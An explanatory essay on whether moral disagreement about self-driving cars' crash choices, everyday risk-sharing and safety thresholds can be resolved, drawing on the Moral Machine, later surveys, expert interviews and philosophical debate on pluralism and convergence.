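# Can moral disagreement about self-driving cars be resolved, and must it be before they are deployed?

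## What is the disagreement about, and what would count as agreement?

A self-driving car drives itself with no human driver ready to take over, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. Much of the literature calls it an autonomous vehicle. By September 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In Germany, the company was only about to start mapping streets and testing, with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

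Somebody has to decide in advance how a self-driving car brakes, turns and gives way, and the decision affects who gets hurt. Human drivers make these choices one at a time, mostly by habit, but a software team makes them for a whole fleet, which opens them to public argument in a way that one driver's choices are not. That argument often fails to separate three moral questions: whom the car should protect when it cannot avoid harming someone, how its ordinary driving should spread risk among road users, and how safe it has to be before a government allows it on the road. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, makes a separate recommendation on each.

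### Crash dilemmas, everyday risk and the safety threshold

A crash dilemma is a situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the vehicle's programming affects who is harmed. The idea comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967: a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends give a road version in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. A group of pedestrians runs into the street, and the car can miss them only by turning onto the pavement, where it will kill one person. Cases like this have dominated public discussion, partly because of the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

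Trolley-style dilemmas may hardly ever happen on the road. A car going slowly enough to make a considered choice can usually avoid the crash, and a car going too fast to avoid it may not have enough control to choose. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants this for the sake of argument but thinks the cases are still useful. Physicists use the ideal gas law to predict how real gases behave, even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, philosophers can use simplified dilemmas to work out which features of an act matter morally, and those features also occur in messier collisions. That seems right, but it leaves open how the car should behave during the many hours when no crash is imminent.

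Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of the unprotected left turn, a turn across oncoming traffic. If, to use invented figures, one such turn in ten million injures somebody, no individual driver has much reason to worry. But a fleet that makes 200,000 of these turns a day makes 73 million a year, so its operator should expect about seven injuries a year. The operator could send the cars round the block instead, but passengers would arrive later. So whoever writes the routing software is deciding how much delay to accept to prevent an injury.

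The passenger gains time, while people in oncoming cars and on the crossing carry part of the risk. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. On that view, the pedestrian presumably has a stronger claim to protection than the passenger, who at least chose the ride.

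Even a self-driving car's position in its lane shifts risk from some people to others. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent for a car that can move away from a truck for its own safety, although this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also covers the opposite policy, where the car leaves extra room for the more vulnerable road user.

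In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan connect crash dilemmas to everyday risk with an argument about "statistical trolleys". Every complex manoeuvre, they point out, slightly changes the relative chances of harm to passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. The change is minute for one person on one trip, but over thousands of cars and millions of miles it shows up in the death statistics. Suppose crashes involving one model kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and crashes involving another kill one passenger for every seven pedestrians. Society then has to decide whether to accept the difference, much as if someone had programmed the second car to sacrifice pedestrians, even though neither car ever faced a choice between two victims. As a precedent, many regulators banned bull bars, the rigid grilles on the front of some cars,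 because the bars did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles.

The ratios can mislead without total deaths. If the 1-to-7 model kills eight people in a year and the 1-to-2 model kills thirty over the same mileage, the first has killed seven pedestrians and the second twenty, even though the first has the worse ratio for pedestrians. Krügel and Uhl argue that the statistical reading also neglects the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. They compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. Expected deaths are lower in the first case (0.5 against 0.67), but a fatal crash is less likely in the second, so people who agree that deaths are bad can still disagree about which risk the car should take.

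Some of the conflict over risk may be avoidable. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares three ways of planning a car's path: one that spreads risk fairly, a "selfish" one that minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. Taking risk into account lowered it for all road users. The moral argument is about what to do after engineers have made the improvements that make nobody worse off.

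The remaining question is how safe the cars must be. According to Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, several policy reports propose as a minimum that the cars be provably safer than the average human driver, while members of the public tend to demand much more. Either standard needs a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. The Commission's experts, Bonnefon and colleagues, add a fairness condition that no category of road user should face more risk from the new cars than under the benchmark. They apply it to each new model or update rather than to the average across all the cars. A model that halved total deaths but killed more cyclists than human drivers do would fail this condition, even though it would be safer than the average driver.

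### Three moral theories

Utilitarianism holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Himmelreich suggests that a utilitarian would probably let the fleet make left turns, on the assumption that quicker journeys create more happiness than trips round the block.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means. A Kantian would object to a system that saves five pedestrians by driving an occupied car into the path of a runaway car, because the system uses the passenger as a barrier.

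Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. In a related thought experiment, John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", people choose principles without knowing their position in society. If they were choosing principles for self-driving cars, they would not know whether they would be the passenger or the cyclist.

These theories imply the same choice in most driving situations, but they conflict in cases like one of Keeling's, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill people in it. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. Anyone who thinks that only the amount of harm matters has to favour ramming the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and takes the case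 as evidence that doing harm differs morally from allowing it.

### What kind of disagreement this is

People can be at odds without disagreeing about morality. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) gives three examples of people at odds, and only the last is a moral disagreement. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, which is a dispute about fact. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling; neither is mistaken, and they need a compromise. Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give up holidays and donate the money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no obligation to. Emma and Fred disagree about morality even if they want the holiday equally and both want to take it only if it is permissible.

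Disagreements about self-driving cars tend to involve questions of fact, taste and morality. Better crash data could settle the factual question of whether a detour round the block prevents injuries. A passenger's preference for a brisk or gentle ride is a matter of taste. Whether that passenger may save two minutes by slightly increasing a stranger's risk is a moral question, and people could still disagree about it even with perfect data.

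How long these disagreements will last is harder to say, and three ideas that bear on the question are easy to confuse. Moral pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral values or principles, with no single formula for ranking them when they conflict. A pluralist might hold, for example, that safety, freedom of movement and fairness to cyclists each matter in their own right. Relativism is the view that moral truth itself depends on a culture or standpoint, so that two people from different cultures could give opposite answers and both be right. Pluralists need not accept relativism, since they can think it wrong in every culture to run over a pedestrian to save ten seconds and still find the left turn a hard case.

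Reasonable pluralism, an idea Himmelreich takes from Rawls, is the claim that informed people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about morality in a free society. Himmelreich adds that this does not make every moral theory equally good. A committed utilitarian could consistently accept reasonable pluralism, believing that utilitarianism is true and moral pluralism therefore false, but that many sensible people will never be persuaded.

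### Four levels of agreement

If a utilitarian and a Kantian had to design the car together for the case of the pedestrians in the street and the person on the pavement, they could try to agree on a theory. One would have to convert the other, and that might still not be enough. Robinson points out that even if everyone accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge choices by their consequences, they would be unlikely to agree on which version.

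People who disagree about self-driving cars could try to agree on a principle, such as "save as many lives as possible" or "never steer at someone who was in no danger". People with different moral theories can share a principle, especially a vague one. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) write, "Everyone agrees that autonomous cars ought to save lives," which is roughly true.

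People who agree on a moral principle can still disagree about how to train the car. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to maximise lives saved and are choosing training examples for the car's software. One wants half of the examples to be crash scenarios, so that the car does the right thing in a crash. The other wants none, because training on rare crashes could make the car worse at the ordinary driving that prevents them. If the second programmer is right, the policy that saves the most lives may produce a car that occasionally hits a group of people and spares one person on the pavement.

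One concrete rule is that the car should brake, and should not swerve if swerving would endanger someone else. Lawlor (2022) defends a rule of this kind and argues that even people who would divert the trolley should accept it. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know about the situation. The Kantian can accept the rule because the car never aims at a bystander, and the utilitarian can accept it because it minimises expected harm. But their agreement is secure only as long as Davnall's claim holds. If better sensors or tyres made swerving safer in some cases, the utilitarian would want to change the rule and the Kantian might not.

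Finally, they could agree on a decision procedure. Both might accept that the transport ministry should choose the rule after public hearings, and that they will abide by its choice even if they think it mistaken. They would then be treating the rule as legitimate, meaning that it has authority even over people who disagree with it, usually because of how it was made. People can also disagree about procedures, including whether the manufacturer should have a say in the decision.

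Consensus means that nearly everyone concerned agrees, and it can exist at any one of these levels without existing at the others. Convergence means only that people's views move closer together over time, and they may stop well short of consensus.

Himmelreich has written that the hard questions of everyday traffic "require a city or society to agree on answers". Whether such agreement is achievable, or even necessary, depends a great deal on whether it is agreement on a theory, a principle, a rule or only a procedure. The first question is whether people who now disagree about crash dilemmas, everyday risk and the safety threshold can converge, and if so, at which of these levels. The second is whether a government may rightly allow self-driving cars on public roads before they do, or must wait for agreement at some level.

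## What do surveys show people disagree about?

Most of the evidence on how far people disagree comes from surveys about crash dilemmas. By far the largest is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than two million people had visited the site.

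### The Moral Machine

Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. A program made up each group from one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included a girl, an elderly man, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session had thirteen dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve tested each of six contrasts twice: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and high against low social status. The program also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. There were nine contrasts in all, and about 26 million possible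 dilemmas.

Because the other features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival. Visitors spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old, a difference of 0.49. Each of these dilemmas set a younger group against an older one, so visitors must have saved the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The weakest preference, for staying on course over swerving, was 0.06, or about 53% to 47%.

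Awad and colleagues then calculated scores on all nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar scores, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

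The differences between clusters are easy to overestimate. The main chart shows standardised scores, which divide a country's distance from the average by the typical spread between countries, so a small gap looks large if all countries are close together. The raw country scores that Awad and colleagues plot in their supplementary material give a better idea of the size. Converted into shares of choices, these scores are approximately as follows.

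| Preference, strongest first | Share of choices favouring it, from lowest to highest country | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 65–85% | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | 70–80% | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over old | 70–80% | Weakest in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 63–73% | About the same in all three clusters |
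| High status over low status | 60–75% | Weakest in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
| Fit people over large people | 53–63% | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | 50–65% | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 50–60% | About the same in all three clusters |
| Staying on course over swerving | 50–55% | Weak everywhere |

Two people disagree in direction if one would save the child and the other would save the pensioner. They differ only in strength if both would save the child, but one would change their mind more readily when something else counted against saving the child. On this evidence, countries hardly disagree in direction. Even where respondents cared least about age, they saved the younger group about seven times in ten. Some countries are nearly indifferent on the weaker preferences, such as the one for women over men,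 but they don't hold the opposite preference.

Almost 500,000 visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and Awad and colleagues found that none of these changed the direction of any preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, although women did so more often.

Differences in strength still matter when two preferences conflict. Two people might both prefer to spare the young and to spare the greater number. But if one gives more weight to youth and the other to numbers, they will disagree about whether a car should hit one child or two pensioners. Awad and colleagues consider these two preferences arguably the most important for policymakers, and both vary with culture. Respondents in individualistic countries gave more weight to numbers, while those in collectivist countries, where respect for older people is stronger, gave less weight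 to youth.

National averages also leave unclear how much people within a country disagree. If 75% of choices favour the young, perhaps a quarter of the population would always save the old, which would be outright disagreement. Or perhaps everybody would save the old in certain circumstances, such as when the young people are jaywalking, in which case there might be no disagreement at all.

Some of the variation between countries may reflect different circumstances more than different principles. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues presume that this is because they live where people break rules more often and face weaker punishment for it. If so, attitudes to jaywalking could converge as institutions become more alike, without anyone being persuaded by an ethical argument. Respondents from countries with greater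 economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more strongly, although this correlation cannot show which influences the other.

### Who answered, and what they could choose

The respondents were volunteers. About 70% were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to university. To test whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's mix of age, gender, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is partly reassuring, but reweighting works only if people who play an online game about car crashes think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who don't. The team also did this check only for the United States, and some countries had barely a hundred respondents.

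Even with a better sample, surveys of this kind would measure what people think on average, which is not the same as what is ethical, as LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*.

The more damaging objection is that a visitor who thought the car should ignore gender had no button for saying so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered, using roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. About half of their 2,352 participants had to choose which group the car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

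Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray concluded that most people do not want cars to discriminate by personal features such as age and gender, a position that matches the guidelines of Germany's ethics commission. In a further study, 89.9% of participants preferred to allow on the road a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, over one whose decisions also depended on who those people were.

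Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording favoured equality. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggest that the third could be described just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But for half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The most popular answer on jaywalking changed, with 53.1% now preferring to spare the people who obeyed the law.

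Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After the thirteen dilemmas, users could set a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should make no difference. More than 585,000 people moved at least one slider. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course versus swerving, the most common answer was the midpoint. The only clear reversal was on social status. Users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but wanted the car to treat them the same when they could state a policy directly.

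The sliders may also have biased users' answers toward their earlier choices, because each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference based on those choices. Even so, the two methods give similar results for most features. People do not want a car to choose victims by gender, fitness or social status, and when they appear to, it is largely because they were made to pick a side.

Survey results about age are harder to interpret. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% of participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, while the Moral Machine's users still favoured the young when they could choose equality. The samples and the wording both differed, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth. Awad and colleagues suggest that many people may have no settled view, and that the two methods may bring out different parts of their "fragmented,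 inconsistent" preferences.

"Equal treatment" is also vague as an instruction to a car. It could mean choosing at random, staying in lane whoever is there, or saving the most people regardless of who they are. Participants who all chose equality might still disagree about what the car should do.

### Approving of a car and buying it

Even people who agree about what a car should do may not want to own one that does it. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of American residents, with 182 to 451 participants in each. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

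Another survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member or a co-worker. Those who imagined a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, somewhat above the midpoint of the scale. But their median rating of how likely they were to buy such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at the expense of 10 or 20 pedestrians.

This is a social dilemma because each person does best when everyone else's car minimises deaths and their own car protects them. If everyone chooses a car that protects its own passengers, more people die. Governments often solve such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as some do with childhood vaccination. But when the researchers asked participants whether the law should enforce these sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, the median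 likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths in a crash could increase deaths overall, because fewer people would switch to a safer technology.

Most of the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy is not moral disagreement in Robinson's sense. Someone who wants a protective car can accept that a self-sacrificing one would be more ethical, just as some people who eat meat think they shouldn't. Opposition to regulation is closer to moral disagreement. A person can admire kidney donors without wanting the state to make donation compulsory, and may likewise admire passengers who die to save pedestrians without wanting the state to require that sacrifice.

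The figures also date from 2015, when almost nobody had ridden in a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap might not last. The gap may matter less for driverless taxis, since the operator buys the car and the passenger only chooses a ride.

Some people may want a compromise. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey by Sui of 460 participants, who were reluctant to sacrifice themselves to save five people, but also reluctant to let five people die to save one pedestrian. They preferred a "hybrid" design, which protected the occupant's life but minimised deaths when only pedestrians were at risk. They also said they would buy it, so the hybrid may come closer than either pure rule to something people would both approve of and use.

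### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

If self-interest affects what people would buy, it might also affect what they think is right. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) tested this with 184 people in virtual reality in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. Participants watched a car approach two groups, viewing the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian in one of the groups, or an uninvolved observer. They saw the car veer each way in turn, with the animation stopping just before the collision, and chose the more acceptable action. A second study used simpler animations.

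Across the two studies, people who took the pedestrian's position preferred that the car endanger its occupants rather than the pedestrian. But they showed no such bias when they could save themselves only by endangering other pedestrians, so selfishness alone does not explain the preference. They may have thought that the people in the car had accepted some of the risk.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found a stronger effect. In four experiments, what people wanted the car to do depended heavily on whether they judged as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and those judging as a passenger or pedestrian tended to protect themselves even when more people would die as a result. However, people became more willing to save the larger group as the number of lives at stake rose. Mayer (2022)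 reports in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, a dissertation that includes this work, that this shift appeared in every perspective and somewhat narrowed the gap between them. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were offering to sacrifice themselves merely to look good.

People's choices also depend on whether they have time to think. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* covers seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions. People who decided intuitively were more likely to sacrifice the passenger and spare the pedestrian, while those who had time to deliberate moved towards minimising deaths. Instructing participants to judge as neutral observers did not necessarily remove the bias.

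These results make the disagreement look worse in one way, because there may be no neutral survey. A researcher who describes the crash from inside the car will get different answers from one who describes it from the pavement. But the disagreement also looks less serious, because most people are both passengers and pedestrians, often on the same day, so part of the conflict is between one person's judgements at different times. Kallioinen and colleagues mention other researchers' suggestion that people who explicitly consider a crash from both sides may become more consistent. That would bring views slightly closer together without requiring anybody to change their moral theory. It would work less well for people who are almost always on one side, such as someone who walks everywhere and can't afford the taxis.

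### What the experts think

Members of the public may disagree because they know little about self-driving cars, in which case the people who build and regulate the cars should agree more. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 such experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing the cars and three of whom held positions in regulatory bodies. They asked the experts about two scenarios. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the car must either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each expert answered, the interviewers changed details, such as adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the answer would change.

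The experts disagreed. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, ten to obeying the rules of the road, and ten to who was responsible for the risk, with some giving more than one reason. Five thought it mattered whether a victim was a good or valuable person, a kind of distinction that most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore. Three insisted on protecting the occupant regardless of the details.

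The experts sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Several thought that a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road was responsible for the crash. Another rejected the idea of a wrong side, saying it "strips people of their own public space." In the boulder case, eight refused to let the car kill the pedestrian, however many people were inside it, because the occupants had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had not agreed to the risk. One applied this even to children in the car, reasoning that their parents had accepted the risk for them.

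Sixteen experts changed their answer in at least one of the two scenarios, thirteen kept their answers in both, and eleven wavered without settling on an answer. The remaining six avoided the question, one of them by objecting that the car has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles. The changes of mind are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because an expert who would save one person but switches when a school bus appears on the other side may be applying the same principle to a different case.

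Because each expert got different follow-up questions, the counts cannot show which principle is most popular in the industry. Nearly all the experts also worked in Western countries. But the interviews suggest that technical knowledge alone would not end the disagreement.

### Agreement, division and artefacts

People agree most widely that a car should save humans before animals and, other things being equal, more people rather than fewer. The preference for saving more people appears in forced choices, in surveys that include equal treatment as an option, and among passengers, pedestrians and observers. People also widely agree that gender, fitness and social status should not decide who dies, at least in the United States and Britain, where Bigman and Gray did their research. The Moral Machine's format probably explains why its results seem to show otherwise. The weak preference for staying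 on course may not mean much either, since respondents most often set the slider to indifference.

It remains unclear whether people disagree about age. They do disagree about how to treat pedestrians who break the law, whether passengers should bear more of the risk because they chose to travel, and whether the state may impose a rule that sacrifices passengers. Better wording would not remove these disputes, since the experts argued about the first two in long interviews and gave reasons for their answers. These disputes are also the most likely to matter outside crash dilemmas. Every car needs a policy on how much to slow down for someone who might step out against the lights, even though it never needs to detect whether that person is an executive.

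These surveys offer little direct evidence about that kind of everyday risk. Participants in the Moral Machine knew for certain who would die, whereas a real car has to act on small probabilities of harm. Someone who would spare the law-abiding pedestrian in a forced choice might still want the car to brake early for a jaywalker if this only delayed the passenger by a few seconds.

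## Are there good reasons to think the disagreement will persist?

Surveys show that people disagree now, which leaves open whether they always will. Some philosophers expect moral disagreement to last, because they think that people who had all the facts and reasoned carefully would still give different answers. Applied to self-driving cars, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Informed people who reason in good faith disagree about how self-driving cars should distribute harm and risk.
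2. Much of that disagreement would survive even if everyone had the facts right.
3. When the values at stake conflict, there is no neutral way to rank them, that is, no method that people on every side would accept.
4. So people are unlikely to reach a consensus on the ethics of self-driving cars.

The last step doesn't specify what the consensus would be about. This matters because the argument is much more convincing for moral theories than for the rules a car should follow.

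### Why careful people might still disagree

The best-known defence of step 2 comes from Rawls, who thought that much moral disagreement results from the "burdens of judgement", difficulties that affect even people who are not ignorant, prejudiced or selfish. They arise even in Himmelreich's example of the left turn across traffic, where a fleet operator must either accept a few injuries a year or send every car round the block. The evidence is complicated, since the detour has risks of its own. People can agree that safety and speed both matter but weigh them differently. Terms such as "unreasonable delay" are vague. Experience also affects judgement, so someone whose brother was killed by a turning car may see the risk differently from a nurse who loses pay for arriving late.

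Brändle and Schmidt (2021) apply Rawls's ideas to self-driving cars in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*. They argue that reasonable pluralism is a problem for any proposed solution to crash dilemmas, and equally for any proposal about how to distribute risk in ordinary driving.

One reason to believe step 3 is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. Philosophers test for this by imagining a small improvement to one option. Suppose someone cannot say whether the fleet should make the left turn or take the detour. If the two policies were exactly equally good, making the detour one second shorter would break the tie. If the saved second makes no difference to this person's judgement, it seems that neither policy is better and they are not equally good. The test is not conclusive, because the person might just be unsure which policy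 is better.

People could agree on a rule even if the values behind it were incommensurable. Transport departments put a money value on preventing a death to decide which junctions to rebuild, although few people think that lives and money naturally share a scale. But if the values are incommensurable, someone who proposes a somewhat different figure need not be making a mistake, so no argument could show that they were.

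*Autonomous Vehicles and Normative Pluralism* (Smilansky 2022) also discusses pluralism in connection with self-driving cars. In *Pluralism and the Design of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Henschke and Arora defend epistemic rather than metaphysical pluralism. Roughly, a metaphysical pluralist thinks that there really are several basic values, whereas an epistemic pluralist thinks that considering several values is the best way to reach good moral judgements. Henschke and Arora want designers to consider several values both for the individual vehicle and for the whole system of vehicles. Considering only the vehicle can lead to a different judgement from considering the system, as in cases like the left turn. An epistemic pluralist can still hope that somebody will eventually discover how to rank the values, so this kind of pluralism gives a reason to expect disagreement now but doesn't imply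 that it is permanent.

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that building ethics into intelligent systems cannot guarantee that they will behave ethically, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. This conclusion is weaker than step 4, because a car could follow rules that nearly everyone accepts and still sometimes do the wrong thing. It also applies more broadly, because designers who agreed on every moral question would still face computational limits and a complex world. Some researchers respond to the disagreement by proposing machines designed to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is true. This works around the disagreement without ending it.

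Consequentialists also disagree among themselves, as Robinson noted. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, which summarises a paper by Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, describes consequentialism as having many "free variables". One consequentialist might count deaths, while another counts years of life lost. If a car must hit either a child with seventy years left to live or two pensioners with ten years each, the first will want it to hit the child and the second the pensioners.

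### How divided are philosophers?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to achieve. Nobody has achieved those conditions, but professional philosophers may come closest. They have the relevant training, know one another's arguments, and have spent years thinking about the questions. If they still disagree, better education alone probably won't lead everyone else to agree.

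In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. In the standard trolley case, about 63% said that one ought to switch the trolley towards the one person, and 13% said that one ought not to. In the footbridge case, where pushing a man off a bridge will save five people on the track below, 22% were in favour of pushing and 56% were against. Most of the rest were undecided, found the question too unclear, or thought there was no fact of the matter.

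Philosophers disagree about how far one may go to save five people, but hardly any think pushing is easier to justify than switching. Of the 1,401 whose answers to the two questions PhilPapers compared, 690 favoured switching but not pushing, 370 favoured both, 334 favoured neither, and only 7 favoured pushing but not switching.

This is fairly good evidence for step 2. Better information could not have settled either question, because both specify who will die. Philosophers' views also show little sign of converging over time. In comparable departments, the share in favour of switching fell from 68.2% in the 2009 survey to 66.2% in the 2020 survey, and the share against rose from 7.6% to 11.9%. Part of the rise may be because fewer respondents said they were unfamiliar with the problem. But philosophers who answered both surveys also moved towards not switching.

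The division over theories is deeper. About 37% of survey respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, on which the right act is roughly what a person of good character would do. Another 32% favoured deontology, the family of theories that includes Kant's, and 31% favoured consequentialism. These figures overlap because respondents could choose more than one answer. Most philosophers also seem to accept something like the burdens of judgement, since 70% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

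The sample consists mainly of analytic philosophers who work in English, so it may understate how much philosophers disagree worldwide. But some of the disagreement may come from bias. The order in which philosophers read trolley cases affects their judgements, about as much as it affects other people's. This gives optimists some hope, since under ideal conditions philosophers would presumably not hold views that depend on the order of the cases.

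### Does disagreement show that there are no moral facts?

Robinson distinguishes two problems that moral disagreement creates for artificial intelligence. The practical problem is how engineers should design a system when people disagree about what it ought to do. The sceptical problem is that the disagreement may make people doubt that there are any moral facts for the system to follow. The argument in the numbered steps concerns only the practical problem, so someone can accept all of it and still firmly believe that there are moral facts.

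The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended the sceptical view in 1977. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and Mackie thought that differences in ways of life explain this better than the idea that people perceive objective values, but usually badly. On this account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. People in countries with weaker legal institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, which may be another example.

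As Mackie acknowledged, variation alone does not show that there are no moral facts. Scientists disagree too, but few people conclude that there are no scientific facts. Mackie's explanation is also compatible with moral truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. People who approve of jaywalking because they grew up with it may still be right or wrong to approve of it.

A sceptic therefore needs another premise, such as one from the philosopher David Wiggins: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Given this premise, continued disagreement under favourable circumstances would count against moral facts. People who believe in moral facts can reply that very few arguments take place in such circumstances. They can also concede that some moral questions have no correct answer, perhaps because the values involved are incommensurable,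 but insist that others do. But thoughtful people ought to notice when a question has no answer and stop taking sides, and in the PhilPapers survey only 6% of philosophers thought that there was no fact of the matter in the switch case.

Disagreement might itself give people a reason to be less confident. According to conciliationism, someone who learns that an equally well-informed and capable person disagrees with them should give up their belief or hold it less firmly. If a utilitarian and a Kantian both did this, they might still not share a theory, but each would have less reason to insist on programming every car to follow their own. Conciliationism is controversial, though, and some philosophers think people may keep their beliefs despite such disagreement.

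In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) prefer to discuss values instead of ethics. They describe values as "unambiguously relative", and therefore think that researchers should consider explicitly whose values they are discussing. Whose values a self-driving car should reflect is a good question whether or not moral facts exist, since the manufacturer, the passenger and the cyclist may want different things.

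Whether moral facts exist does not determine whether people will come to agree. Half the population might never accept the correct answer about the left turn, even if there is one. People might also come to agree without there being a correct answer, because they grew up with the same kind of traffic.

### The case for convergence

Optimists mostly dispute step 2, because they think much moral disagreement has ordinary causes that people could overcome, such as disagreement about the facts. People often disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects, and the same could be true of sending cars round the block.

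Some moral disagreements are only apparent. A society that accepts polygamy and one that rejects it may share the same basic principles but apply them to different conditions. Similarly, it might be reasonable to blame jaywalkers in a city with a crossing at every corner, but not in a city with hardly any. People from the two cities could seem to disagree about jaywalkers even though they hold the same principle.

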